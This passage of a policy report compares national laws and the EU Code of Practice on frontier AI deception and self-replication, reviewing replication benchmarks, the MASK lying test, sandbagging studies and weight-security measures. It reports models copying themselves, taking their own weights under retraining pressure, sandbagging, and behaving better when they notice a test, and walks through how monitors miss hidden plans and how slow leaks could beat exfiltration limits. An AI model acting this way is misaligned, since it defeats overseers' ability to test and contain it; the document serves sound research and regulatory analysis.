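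Supporters of binding limits can also point out that disclosure protects people mainly when they can act on it. A customer who reads that a chatbot is unreliable can choose another, but if an escaped model attacked the grid and a hospital lost power, the people harmed may never have used the developer's products, and reading its framework would not have protected them. The developer gains from releasing the model and would bear only part of the damage.

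This is a strong argument for eventually having limits. But a sandbagging model could pass a legally required test as easily as a voluntary one, so before setting limits, regulators would need better tests and people outside the company to run or check them.

The testing programme in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill is a reasonable intermediate step because it would apply the same tests to every company without requiring Congress to choose a pass mark first. Its weakness is that the tests may be classified and developers would not have to publish the results. A state could take a smaller step by requiring all large developers to report on a few common tests. New York's office may already have the power to do this.

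California has no comparable process for tightening its own requirements. Its Department of Technology must review SB 53 every year, starting by January 2027, but the review covers only the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. It could change which companies the law applies to, but not what "evading control" means or how those companies should test for it.

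## Other national laws and international statements

Outside China, the EU and the United States, South Korea has the strictest law on frontier models. The law requires developers of the largest models to assess and reduce risks, but it does not mention deception, self-replication or self-modification. Japan and India rely mainly on guidance, the United Kingdom has no law on frontier models, and Brazil's proposed ban covers only harm to people. Several international statements are much more explicit, and the EU copied some of their wording into the AI Act.

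### South Korea's duty for the largest models

South Korea's National Assembly merged 19 bills into a single AI law in December 2024 (Choi, *Analyzing South Korea's Framework Act on the Development of AI*). The law, called the AI Basic Act, took effect on 22 January 2026, along with the decree that fills in its details (International Trade Administration, *South Korea AI Basic Act*). Officials called the Act's safety duties for frontier AI a world first (Jie, 2026, *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*). That claim is doubtful, because the EU's duties for such models had applied since August 2025.

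The safety duties are in Article 32. BSA (2026), a software trade association whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, lists three conditions that an AI must meet before they apply:

- Its training used at least 10²⁶ operations, the figure California also uses.
- It uses state-of-the-art technology.
- It risks having a broad and serious effect on people's lives, physical safety or basic rights.

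The company must then identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the AI's life, and set up a system to monitor and respond to safety accidents. It must also send the results to the Minister of Science and ICT, as NYCU, a Taiwanese university, explains in a commentary on the Act.

Deceptive models could make the third condition hard to apply. Suppose a company trains a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations and tests whether it could seriously harm people, partly to find out whether Article 32 applies. If the model hides its hacking ability, the company may conclude that the risk is small and that it has no duty to investigate further. A threshold based only on computation would avoid this, because a model's behavior in tests does not change the number of operations used to train it. The minister may be able to limit the problem, since the draft decree left further criteria to the ministry, according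 to Chambers and Partners' *Korea Releases Draft Enforcement Decree of the AI Framework Act*.

In August 2026 the ministry was consulting on a draft notice explaining how to comply with Article 32. The draft defines risk as the likelihood and severity of harm to life, physical safety or basic rights. A safety accident occurs when such a risk becomes real, or when an AI failure seriously harms public safety.

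It is unclear whether this covers a model that copies itself. If a coding agent starts a copy on a server its owner already rents, and nobody is hurt, there is no obvious accident. But BSA points out that the basic rights in Korea's constitution include property and privacy, so the answer might change if the agent paid for the server with a customer's credit card or took customers' files. In that case the company would have to report the harm done to customers, and the ministry would learn of the escape only as the cause of that harm.

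BSA considers the definitions too vague. It warns that if companies must report every risk that becomes real, they may assess fewer risks. It wants them to report only concrete harm, such as death, serious injury or major property damage. That rule would be easier to apply, but a model that misled its testers would go unreported until it caused such harm. California's law, which BSA cites as a comparison, avoids this by also counting some deception of the developer as an incident.

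The draft would also cover a company that changes someone else's model so much that Article 32 begins to apply. Suppose a company downloads a model trained with 9.5 × 10²⁵ operations and uses another 6 × 10²⁴ to adapt it. The total, 1.01 × 10²⁶, is over the threshold, so if the model meets the other conditions, the company becomes responsible for all of its risks, including any tendency to deceive testers from the original training. BSA objects that the company cannot see the original training data or test results and should answer only for its own changes. This is a fair complaint, but BSA itself notes that the original developer's model is below the threshold, so under BSA's proposal nobody would have to assess the risks from the original training.

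Enforcement is weak for now. The ministry can order a company to suspend or correct what it is doing, and Venture Square's *The Basic AI Act* puts the fine for ignoring such an order at up to 30 million won (roughly $20,000). Choi lists only three breaches that can lead to a fine, so a company that skipped its risk assessment would probably not be fined unless it also disobeyed an order. The government has promised not to impose fines for at least a year. It will investigate only in exceptional cases involving deaths, human rights violations or national damage, according to Digital Today's *South Korea to enforce AI Framework Act requiring watermarking of AI-generated content*. It would therefore be unlikely to investigate a model that deceived its testers but harmed nobody.

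The rules may still change, because a study group that the ministry set up in March 2026 is reviewing the whole Act. BSA expects the group to consider whether computation is the right measure, and wants the ministry to postpone the notice until the review is finished.

Korea's rules on deceiving users are more specific. Companies must label deepfakes with a visible or audible notice, and an AI-generated video must display a logo throughout, according to ZwillGen's *A Window into South Korea's AI Basic Act*.

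### Japan's reliance on guidelines

Japan's AI Promotion Act has been fully in force since 1 September 2025, according to the OECD. It mainly aims to encourage AI research and use. The English text, Japanese Law Translation's *Act on Promotion of Research and Development, and Utilization of Artificial Intelligence-related* (2025), mentions crime, leaks of personal information and copyright infringement as possible harms. It attributes these to people who use AI for wrong purposes or in inappropriate ways, and does not address an AI that acts against its developer's wishes.

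Article 7 is the closest the Act comes to a duty for companies. Anyone who develops AI products or uses AI in business "must cooperate" with the government's measures. The Act doesn't define a failure to cooperate and contains no penalties. Under Article 16 the government studies cases in which AI has infringed people's rights and can then give companies guidance or advice.

The details are in voluntary documents. Article 13 requires the government to write guidelines that follow international norms. The main ones for companies are the communications and economy ministries' *AI事業者ガイドライン*, or *AI Guidelines for Business* (総務省・経済産業省, 2026). They have a section on advanced AI linked to the Hiroshima AI Process, which the G7 began in 2023 under Japan's presidency. The Process also produced a voluntary code of conduct, under which developers should pay attention to the risk of models copying themselves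 or training other models. The code does not define copying or set a limit.

The guide to safety evaluation from Japan's AI Safety Institute, *AI セーフティに関する評価観点ガイド* (2026), is also voluntary. The institute revised it in July 2026 because companies were increasingly using agents that make their own decisions and connect to outside systems. A model could copy itself under those conditions, so a replication test would fit naturally in the guide.

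If other countries agreed on a test for self-replication, Japan could add it to its guidelines without passing a new law, though companies could still ignore it.

### The United Kingdom, India and Brazil

The British government announced in July 2024 that it would legislate on the most powerful AI models, but it had not introduced a bill by September 2026. That month Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator. The UK AI Security Institute tests models for self-replication, but it depends on developers' cooperation and cannot block a release.

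Britain's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 forbids misleading commercial practices, and the competition authority can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. A hotel whose chatbot falsely claims that rooms are running out could therefore face a large fine. Britain has no equivalent law requiring developers to check whether their models can copy themselves.

India's IT ministry published its AI Governance Guidelines in November 2025. The guidelines list loss of control as an AI risk, alongside malicious use, discrimination and threats to national security. They recommend voluntary measures and the use of existing laws, and do not require companies to test for loss of control.

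Brazil's Senate approved a general AI bill, PL 2338/2023, in December 2024 and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies. The Senate's version would ban AI systems developed or used for the purpose of inducing people to behave in ways that harm health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike the EU ban, Brazil's would depend on purpose alone, so the developer of a chatbot that learned in training to mislead customers would have a better defence in Brazil.

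The table applies the five questions to the closest provision in each country:

| Country and provision | Who must act? | What must they do? | What counts as failure? | Who checks? | What follows? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea, Article 32 | Companies whose AI meets the three conditions | Assess and reduce risks, monitor accidents | Not doing this; no limit on the risk itself | Ministry of Science and ICT | An order, then a fine of up to 30 million won |
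| Japan, Article 7 | Companies that develop or use AI | Cooperate with government measures | Undefined | The government, by studying cases | Guidance or advice |
| United Kingdom, consumer law | Traders | Avoid misleading consumers | A misleading claim likely to affect a purchase | Competition authority | A fine of up to 10% of turnover |
| India, guidelines | Companies, voluntarily | Manage risks, including loss of control | Undefined | No specific body | Nothing |
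| Brazil, Senate bill | Developers and users of AI | Avoid systems with a banned purpose | Having that purpose | Authorities the bill designates | Fines, if the bill becomes law |

Only Korea's provision would require companies to look for dangerous behaviour in a frontier model before anyone is harmed. The British and Brazilian provisions can punish deception of users, but would not address a model that deceives its overseers.

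### What governments have declared together

The EU and 28 countries, including China and the United States, signed the Bletchley Declaration in November 2023. The declaration warns of "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". It mentions deception only in reference to AI that generates deceptive content, and it doesn't mention self-replication.

Ministers went further at the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024. Their statement described severe risks from models able or inclined to evade human oversight, including through deception or by replicating and adapting without human approval. The signatories included South Korea, Japan, Britain and India, none of which has since turned the passage into a binding duty for developers. China did not sign. The ministers also wanted to work towards shared thresholds for severe risks, but the declaration from the following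 summit, in Paris in February 2025, contained none.

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and to open a channel for discussing AI incidents, as Axios reported. The agreement does not create duties for companies, but it could matter if a model escaped, because an American developer cannot switch off a copy running on a server in China. The two governments would need to share technical details quickly, and both may be reluctant to do so if the model is good at hacking.

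### Red lines and company pledges

Scientists have been more willing than governments to propose outright bans. In March 2024 a group that included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao met in Beijing and agreed on five red lines for AI. Three of them concern power-seeking, help with weapons of mass destruction, and autonomous cyberattacks. The other two deal directly with self-replication and deception:

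- No AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. This includes building new systems of similar or greater ability.
- No AI system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could or would cross one of the other red lines.

The scientists' wording on deception is narrower than that of China's 2024 warning, which refers to any AI that may be able to "deceive humans". A model that hides its hacking ability from testers would break the scientists' rule, but a chatbot that falsely praises a user's poetry would not. The narrower rule is easier to defend because it covers only deception that could conceal a serious danger.

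The rule on copying is harder to apply. It forbids an ability that some models may already have. The models Air and colleagues tested made working copies of themselves when told to. A legislator would have to decide whether telling a model to copy itself counts as approval, and whether copying itself in a laboratory is enough to ban a model from ordinary use.

Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Samsung and China's Zhipu AI, made looser commitments at the Seoul summit. They promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk, to publish safety frameworks, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. The commitments don't mention deception or self-replication, so each company could decide whether to set a threshold for either.

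The Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched at the United Nations in September 2025, asked governments to agree on binding limits by the end of 2026. More than 200 prominent people signed the call. Its organisers suggested possible limits on AI that replicates itself without human authorisation and AI that passes itself off as human. Governments have been more willing to accept the limit on impersonation, since the EU and California already require many chatbots to disclose that they are AI.

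### Which statements have reached national law

Recital 110 of the EU's AI Act is the clearest example of a law borrowing from international statements. It refers to risks identified by "international approaches", and repeats the Bletchley Declaration's phrase about unintended issues of control and the Hiroshima code's wording on models that copy themselves or train other models. This language had no practical force until the later Code of Practice.

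The Seoul company commitments have had more influence on how the laws work. Like the commitments, California's law and the EU Code let developers write their own thresholds, but only the Code includes their promise to hold back a model whose risks are unacceptable.

No country covered here has adopted the Beijing scientists' bans on copying and deception. TC260 published China's warning about the same behaviours a few weeks before the scientists' statement, so the warning cannot have come from it. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill defines "scheming" in a way that is close to the scientists' rule on deception, but it would only have the US government test for scheming.

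## Testing for deception and self-replication

Authorities can enforce a limit on deception or self-replication only if someone can measure the behaviour. Self-replication is easier to measure because a tester can check whether a working copy is running at the end of the test. Scores on self-replication tests have risen quickly since 2023, though mostly in simplified settings. Deception is harder to measure because a tester has to work out what a model treats as true before calling its answer a lie, and models may behave better when they detect that they are being tested.

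The EU's Code of Practice sets detailed standards for these tests but no pass mark. Developers choose their own limits, few of which are numerical. xAI's limit on lying is one exception.

### Turning self-replication into tasks

If a law describes a risk as models "escaping", the term is too vague to test directly. A tester needs an outcome that anyone can check, such as a second copy of the model answering requests on another machine. The tester then gives the model tools and access to an isolated group of computers, tells it to copy itself, and checks for that copy at the end.

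A single result of this kind isn't very informative. A model that fails may have failed at the first step or at the last, and a company deciding how carefully to guard a model needs to know which. Letting a model attempt every step on the open internet would also be dangerous. RepliBench, a benchmark that the UK AI Security Institute published in April 2025, therefore tests the steps separately. It covers four areas:

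- obtaining model weights
- obtaining computing power
- starting a copy on that computing power
- keeping the copy running

RepliBench has 20 groups of tasks. In some, the model has to pass the identity checks that financial services run on new customers, and in others it has to buy computing power from a cloud provider.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the original study, scored over 50% on 15 of the 20 groups, according to Air and colleagues. The score was a "pass@10", which counts a task as solved if the model succeeds at least once in ten attempts. This can make an unreliable model look capable. For example, a model with a 7% chance of success on each attempt has a 52% chance of succeeding at least once in ten (1 − 0.93¹⁰ ≈ 0.52). Pass@10 is a suitable measure when a model can retry unnoticed, because it then needs only one success. It is less suitable for attempts on a well-guarded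 system, where a failure might alert the security team.

### The first claims of self-replication

In December 2024, a team at Fudan University in Shanghai announced that two AI systems had copied themselves (Pan, Dai et al., 2024, *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*). The systems were Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B, both of which anyone can download. The team gave each model software for running commands on a computer, told it to replicate itself "as a running instance on the local device", and did not intervene after that. A trial succeeded if it ended with a separate, working copy with the same functions as the original.

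Llama succeeded in five of its ten trials and Qwen in nine of its ten, and neither ever refused. In one of the odder failures, the system identified a possible conflict between programs and shut down the process running its own model, which ended the trial.

The results surprised people partly because OpenAI and Google had reported the lowest level of replication risk for stronger models. Pan and colleagues mostly followed the two companies' methods but added more planning steps to the software around the model. A follow-up in March 2025, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, found that 11 of 32 systems could replicate themselves.

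The main objection to the 2024 experiment is that the models had almost nothing to overcome. Their own files were in the folder where they started work, the machine had enough computing power for a second copy, and there were no security measures to stop them. Air and colleagues make a similar point about the follow-up, in which the model already had access to the machine it was copying itself to. Such a test shows that a model can install and start software it already has, which is only the last part of an escape.

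The sample was also small, so with five successes in ten trials, the true success rate could plausibly be between about 24% and 76%. For Qwen, the range is about 60% to 98%.

The paper's title is also a problem because the Beijing scientists' red line concerns copying without human approval, and here the researchers had asked for the copy. The same applies to a demonstration in which a system copied itself before being shut down, since the researchers had added code instructing it to do so when the shutdown signal arrived. These findings show that the models could copy themselves, but they don't show that either model was inclined to.

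Even so, the study undermined the idea that only the largest models could complete the final steps. It also suggested that a model may look safe in a test partly because the testers gave it little help.

### Higher scores in simplified conditions

The UK AI Security Institute has the longest series of results. It reported a rise in scores from 5% to 60%, based on 11 of the 20 RepliBench evaluations. Two models had passed 60% by summer 2025.

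The institute still considers models unlikely to replicate themselves in real-world conditions. Its tasks are simplified versions of the real actions. The best models do well at the early stages, such as obtaining money and computing power, but struggle to start a copy elsewhere and keep it running. A real attempt would also require the model to complete the stages in sequence without detection. For example, a model with a 60% chance of completing each of four independent stages would complete all four only about 13% of the time (0.6⁴ ≈ 0.13). The UK government's press notice for these results, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025), also stresses that they come from controlled tests.

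But the institute also acknowledges that it may generally underestimate the most its models can do, since better software or more attempts could raise their scores.

Newer experiments test the whole process in one run. In May 2026 Air and colleagues published results for models that had to break into a second machine, move a model's weights there and start a working copy. The Claude models copied a Qwen model instead of themselves. These are the shares of runs that reached each stage, leaving out runs in which the model refused:

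| Model | Weights moved to the second machine | Working copy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 22% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 86% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 97% | 81% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 56% | 33% |

The difference between the two columns would matter a great deal to someone drafting a rule. Opus 4.5 would have triggered a limit of 50% on moving weights, but only Opus 4.6, three months later, would have triggered a limit of 50% on working copies. A limit on the earlier stage gives more warning, and at that stage a company can still stop the copy from starting.

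Air and colleagues also tested whether a copy could make another copy, a stricter standard. A larger Qwen model did this in 9% of runs at the second machine and 6% at the third.

These tests were harder than Fudan's but still fairly easy. Each target had one simple weakness, and the researchers told the models where to find it. The targets also had none of the defences a company would normally have. In the real world, a model would need to find a poorly protected machine with powerful enough hardware, which may be the hardest part. On the other hand, the researchers didn't train any model for the task or tailor the software to it, and doing either might have raised the scores.

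Uuk and colleagues rate the evidence on replication as "speculative". Their review covers studies found up to August 2025 and includes only two on this subject, the Fudan follow-up and RepliBench, whose results conflicted. The 2026 results strengthen the case that models can replicate themselves, but do less to resolve the reviewers' main doubt about whether results from artificial settings carry over to real ones.

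*SOCK* (2025), another benchmark, sorts models into levels by how well they replicate and persist, instead of reporting a percentage. Levels could be easier to match with the risk tiers that the EU's Code requires, because each level describes something a model can do.

### Ability without instructions

In all these tests, researchers tell the model to replicate itself. Testing whether it would do so unprompted is much harder, and the result depends heavily on the situation the researchers create.

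Air and colleagues report that Greenblatt and colleagues trained Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that it would be retrained to comply with harmful requests, then gave it a chance to take its own weights. It did so in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in a control group. In another study, more than half of the models tested tried to replicate when under pressure to keep a service running. The UK institute, by contrast, has seen no spontaneous attempts.

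These findings are compatible because the first two studies gave models a reason to copy themselves, while the institute looked for unprovoked attempts. A regulator would need to decide which situations a model should be able to face without trying to copy itself. If the rule left that choice to companies, they could report a rate of zero by testing only situations that gave the model no reason to try.

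### Telling a lie from a mistake

A hotel chatbot that understates the number of free rooms may have made a mistake by misreading the booking system. But the claim looks much more like a lie if the chatbot gives the right number whenever nobody is trying to sell anything.

The MASK benchmark, which Ren and colleagues published in March 2025, uses this difference:

1. The tester asks the model a question in neutral conditions, in several ways, to find out which answer it consistently gives.
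2. The tester puts the model under pressure to answer differently, for example by giving it the role of a salesperson.
3. The tester compares the answers. If the second contradicts the first, it counts as a lie. If the model refuses or avoids the question, it has neither lied nor been openly honest.

The benchmark has more than 1,500 examples. Many leading models lied often under pressure, and none was openly honest in more than half the cases. Larger models scored higher on factual accuracy but not on honesty.

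MASK could be useful to authorities because it doesn't require anyone to prove what a model intended. It could also help distinguish a chatbot that hallucinates from one that misleads, which matters under the EU's ban on deceptive techniques.

A MASK result is harder to interpret when the pressure to lie comes from an instruction, because a model that plays a dishonest salesperson on request is arguably doing as it was told. MASK is therefore a better test of whether a model will lie for its user than of whether it would mislead its developer.

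### Models that behave better when they notice a test

In September 2025, Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, and OpenAI published a study that dealt more directly with deception of overseers. The researchers looked for "covert actions", such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test. In one scenario, OpenAI's o3 model found a document stating that models would not be released if they did too well on chemistry questions. It then planned to get some of the answers wrong.

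The researchers trained o3 and a smaller model, o4-mini, to consider principles against covert action before doing anything. They then tested both in more than 180 simulated environments. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3, and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

These figures may overstate how close the training came to solving the problem, because the models' written reasoning also showed more awareness of being evaluated after the training. Covert actions became less common when the researchers altered the reasoning to mention a test, and more common when they removed such mentions. At least part of the improvement may therefore have come from models behaving better when they thought they were being tested, though the researchers couldn't establish how much. OpenAI also warned that training against scheming might only teach a model to scheme more carefully.

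The wider evidence is mixed. Uuk and colleagues judge it "weakly plausible" that models deceive strategically. They base this on seven assessments, more than for any other property except possibly models' awareness of their own situation. They rate such awareness "weakly implausible", partly because a model that describes itself correctly may just be repeating its training data, but more generous scoring of the studies could change that rating to "weakly plausible". Their search ended a month before the Apollo and OpenAI study appeared.

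Whichever rating is correct, they seem right to advise regulators to favour tests of what a model does over tests that ask it about itself. A tester learns more by watching whether a coding assistant deletes files without permission than by asking it whether it would.

### Looking for sandbagging

The UK AI Security Institute searched more than 2,700 records of its past tests for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance by a model. An automated monitor found no sign of such intent in the models' reasoning. In a few cases, though, models noticed that they were being evaluated and acted differently.

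This is only partly reassuring, because the monitor could find a plan to underperform only if the model had written it down. The institute has also confirmed that models, including freely available ones several generations behind the best, can sandbag subtly when told to.

The institute has tried two ways of catching deliberate mistakes. One is a monitor that reads the model's answers and reasoning. The other is a "probe", a program trained to recognise signs of deception in the model's internal activity. With small models, probes worked well on both easy and difficult tasks, while monitors became less accurate as the tasks got harder. Both methods did worse with a larger model on a more complex task. On difficult tasks, models make more unintentional mistakes, which are easily confused with deliberate ones.

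False alarms would be a serious problem for a law that relied on such tools. Suppose a model sandbags on 10 answers out of 1,000, and a monitor catches 80% of the sandbagged answers but wrongly flags 5% of the honest ones. The monitor would correctly flag 8 answers and wrongly flag about 50. An authority that treated every flag as a breach would be wrong more than four times out of five, so treating a flag as a reason to investigate would be more sensible.

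### What the EU requires of the tests

Measure 3.2 of the EU's Code requires signatories to evaluate their models with "at least state-of-the-art" methods. The tests must suit the model and the risk, and include open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour. CSET calls the Safety and Security chapter the clearest statement yet of how the EU expects developers to test their models.

Appendix 3, written by Samwald and colleagues, contains the details. It applies to the full assessment that a company completes before release, but not to the lighter tests during development. For a company testing a coding agent for self-replication, its main requirements would be:

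| Subject | What the company must do |
|---|---|
| Rigour | Make sure that the test measures what it claims to measure, that the results hold outside the test, and that others can reproduce them |
| Elicitation | Try hard to bring out the model's full ability, and minimise the risk that it deceives the testers, for example by sandbagging |
| Realism | Give the model the tools it is likely to have in use, and match the skill of people who might misuse it |
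| Staff | Use testers with both technical skill and knowledge of the risk |
| Access | Let testers see as much of the model as they need, which may include its internal activity, its reasoning and a version with the fewest safeguards |
| Time | Allow enough time; at least 20 business days is appropriate for most risks and methods |
| Outsiders | Have qualified independent evaluators test the model too, with two exceptions |

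The elicitation requirement is the closest the Code comes to an obligation to look for sandbagging. The Code suggests giving the model more time to work, better software or further training for the test. The company with the coding agent could fail this requirement by running each replication task once with basic software and accepting the low score. The Fudan team's results show how much such choices may matter.

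The Code gives 20 days as an example, not a minimum. A company that allowed five days would have to explain why five were enough, but it wouldn't automatically have broken the Code.

The rule on outside evaluators has two exceptions. The first is for "similarly safe or safer" models. The second applies if the company looked for evaluators early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. The company must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. This second exception is easy to justify while there are few qualified evaluators, but it could reward a company that offered them unattractive terms.

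After release, Measure 3.5 also requires the company to give an adequate number of outside testers free access to the most capable version of the model and to the version with the fewest safeguards. If the model writes out its reasoning before answering, known as a chain of thought, the testers must be able to read that too. The company can't normally delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days, and it can't train its models on their tests without permission. The restriction on training helps keep the tests useful, because a model trained on them may recognise similar tests later.

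The hardest requirement to meet is that results hold outside the test. None of the 19 studies that Uuk and colleagues reviewed did well on this. They doubt that any study can for the most dangerous abilities, because the only fully realistic test of whether a model can escape is to give it a real opportunity to do so. A strict reading of Appendix 3 would then require something that no responsible company could provide. The AI Office will probably have to accept the most realistic test that is still safe and expect a larger safety margin in return.

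Outsiders can't easily judge how well companies meet these standards. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares what eight developers reported about their methods with the Code's rules on elicitation. The practices it records include flexible limits on how much text a model may produce in hacking tests. But a public report may leave out work that a company did, so a gap in such a comparison doesn't prove a breach.

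In their voluntary guidance, Barrett and colleagues advise developers to track important risks that nobody can yet measure. This is sensible for deception, because people can easily assume that a risk without a score doesn't exist.

### How a recognised test distorts every threshold

Suppose a model can complete 70% of a set of replication tasks. Whenever it recognises a test it holds back and completes only 20%. Its score then depends on how often it recognises one:

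| Share of tests the model recognises | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 70% |
| 20% | 60% |
| 50% | 45% |
| 80% | 30% |

If the company's limit is 50%, the model fails when it recognises a fifth of the tests and passes when it recognises half, though its ability is the same.

The effect could also make a newer, more capable model look much less dangerous than an older one. The newer model might be able to complete 90% of the tasks but score only 34% because it recognised 80% of the tests. An older model that could complete only 60% of the tasks and recognised no tests would score 60%.

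Lowering the limit is a poor solution. A limit of 25% would catch both models in this example, but it would also block honest models that pose little risk. A model that recognised every test would still score 20% and pass.

Testers can make their tests more realistic, or compare a model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in ordinary use. They can also read the model's reasoning, which has been one of the more useful methods because models have sometimes written that they thought they were being tested. Reading the reasoning works only while it is readable and reflects what the model is doing, a property researchers call monitorability. In September 2026 OpenAI acknowledged reduced monitorability in its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra.

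The Code offers limited protection if this continues. It gives evaluators access to chains of thought "if available", and mentions efforts to keep reasoning transparent only as an example of a safeguard. A company could therefore give evaluators everything the Code requires, even if the reasoning they see reveals little. The company would then have a good reason to use a larger safety margin, because one of its main checks on sandbagging would be weaker.

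### The limits developers have set

Developers' safety frameworks determine what happens after a test. They also have some legal force, since California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. The frameworks change often, so the versions matter:

| Framework | Closest limit | A number? | What follows if a model passes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.0 (2026) | Self-replication, which the company removed from its thresholds | No | Nothing automatic |
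| OpenAI, version 2 (2025) | Self-replication and sandbagging, as subjects for research | No | Release can go ahead |
| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | Reasoning that could help a model to undermine human control | No | Further safeguards, such as automated monitoring of its reasoning |
| xAI (August 2025) | Lying on the MASK benchmark | Yes, 50% | xAI should not deploy the model |

When the Fudan team published its first paper in 2024, leading companies' guidelines placed self-replication at the highest level of risk. Anthropic and OpenAI have since downgraded it, while models' measured ability to copy themselves has been rising. One can reasonably argue that a model that can copy itself but can't break into well-protected systems may not be very dangerous, and that a threshold for hacking might catch the dangerous cases. But copying becomes a threat in combination with other abilities,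 and a company that no longer has a threshold for it has less reason to notice when a model acquires all of them.

xAI's limit is the most concrete of the four. Its framework allows deployment only if a model lies in fewer than half of the MASK examples, so anyone with the score can tell whether the model passed. The company reported a rate of 43% for Grok 4. The limit is also very loose, because a model could lie in 49 cases out of 100 and still qualify. MASK has been public since 2025, so a model might also score well because it had seen similar examples in training.

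xAI has signed the safety chapter of the EU's Code, under which companies should base their risk tiers for loss of control on what a model can do. They may also consider its tendencies, but only in addition to its capabilities. A rate of lying measures a tendency, so xAI would probably need another measure, such as a replication test, to satisfy the Code.

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows what a framework written specifically for the Code might look like, which none of these four examples does. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, wrote it for an imaginary developer. The draft binds no company, and METR says that it isn't a recommendation and might not fully comply with the Code.

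The example has two tiers for loss of control. The first is numerical and concerns how well a model can do AI research. The second concerns sabotage, which is closer to deception and self-replication. A model reaches this second tier if it could weaken the company's security enough to take its own weights, get around monitoring, or set up lasting unauthorised copies of itself inside the company with access to computing power.

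A developer could still deploy a model that reached the sabotage tier. Before using it internally, the developer would have to monitor the model's reasoning automatically, limit its permissions and require human oversight of high-stakes decisions. The developer would also have to disclose publicly that the model had reached the tier, even if it never released the model. This is more than California's law requires for a model that stays inside the company.

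But the sabotage tier has no numerical threshold. METR acknowledges that its descriptions don't always explain how to measure a tier, while the Code requires every tier to be measurable. A developer that copied METR's description would have to add its own test and score. It might decide that a model reaches the tier if it can move its weights out of a realistic copy of the company's network in more than 5% of attempts. The AI Office could then at least ask why the company chose 5%, how many attempts it ran, and what it did to make sure the model was trying.

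## Safeguards against models that copy or change themselves

A company can use a replication test to find out whether its model can copy itself, but the test doesn't stop the model from doing so. To prevent an escape, the company has to secure the model's weights, and the EU's Code of Practice explains in some detail how.

The rules on models that change are less well suited to the problem. EU product law requires a new approval when certain AI systems change, but it was designed more for engineers' updates than for systems that alter themselves. Companies that use AI to build their next model have to disclose this in some cases, but few rules require more than disclosure.

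### How the Code protects model weights

Commitment 6 of the Code requires signatories to protect their models, and the hardware the models run on, against theft and unauthorised access or release. A company first sets a "Security Goal" that names the attackers it intends to withstand, who must include outside criminals and insiders. Samwald and colleagues describe the outsiders as having the skills of about ten experienced professionals, good equipment for cyberattacks, several months and a budget of up to €1 million, but no initial access to the company.

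The Code's definition of "insider threats" covers hostile operations by humans, AI models and AI systems with access to sensitive resources, and gives self-exfiltration as an example. The Code doesn't describe the model's skills as it does the criminals', but the company must take its models' current and expected abilities into account. A company whose model does well on hacking tests should therefore need stronger defences than one whose model does badly.

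Appendix 4 lists the measures. Suppose the invented coding agent from the EU example finds a password to the server that stores its weights and tries to start a copy on a rented machine:

| What the agent tries | Safeguards in Appendix 4 | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Logging in to the server | A second proof of identity; access only for software and people that need it, checked at least every six months | An engineer may have given the agent access for its work |
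| Reading the weights | Encryption of at least 256-bit strength, with the keys in a security chip | The server has to decrypt the weights to run the model |
| Copying the weights to another machine | A register of every device and location that holds them, and alerts if they go to a device the company doesn't manage | The agent may first copy them to a machine the company does manage |
| Sending the weights out | Limits on how much data can leave through software with access to them | A slow leak may go unnoticed |
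| Renting a machine and starting the copy | A sandbox, which isolates the agent from other systems | The sandbox may have a flaw, or the agent's tools may reach outside it |

For the second problem in the table, the Code adds "confidential computing" where appropriate. This uses special hardware to protect the weights even while the model is running.

Limits on output delay an agent that tries to send out its weights. If the weights take up 1 terabyte and the connection allows 10 megabytes a second, the agent could send everything out in about 28 hours, perhaps over a weekend. At 100 kilobytes a second, it would need almost four months, or about a month if it could compress the weights to a quarter of their size. The Code lets each company choose its own limit, but a company that used one limit for all its models would protect the smallest ones least, because an agent could send out a 50-gigabyte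 model at 100 kilobytes a second in less than six days.

The Code links sandboxes to self-exfiltration more directly than it does any other measure. An agent can be sandboxed because it doesn't need access to its own weights to work. One server can read the weights and run the model, while the model's commands run on a separate virtual machine with no route back to that server. But customers often want an agent to use email, buy things or manage servers, and each of these tasks requires an opening in the sandbox. Engineers who ask the agent to maintain the company's own servers may remove the separation altogether.

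A company can replace any of the listed measures with another that achieves the same objective, if it justifies the change in its Model Report. It can also phase the measures in as a model becomes more capable. This saves money early in training, but a company that underestimates what its model can do could add the sandbox too late.

Commitment 6 is easier to enforce than the Code's rules on acceptable risk because an official can check whether the register of copies exists.

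### When the duty to protect weights ends

The duty to guard the weights lasts until the company securely deletes them or publishes them for anyone to download. Guarding published weights would be pointless, but publishing them also makes it easier for a model to copy itself.

Measure 4.2 allows a company to publish a model only if it has judged the risk acceptable. The company needs to be more certain of this than it would be for a model on its own servers, because it can later take the file off its website but can't recall the copies other people have made.

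The Code also exempts a model from all of Commitment 6 if its capabilities are "inferior" to those of at least one model anyone can download. This makes sense for theft, since a criminal who can get a better model for free has little reason to steal a worse one.

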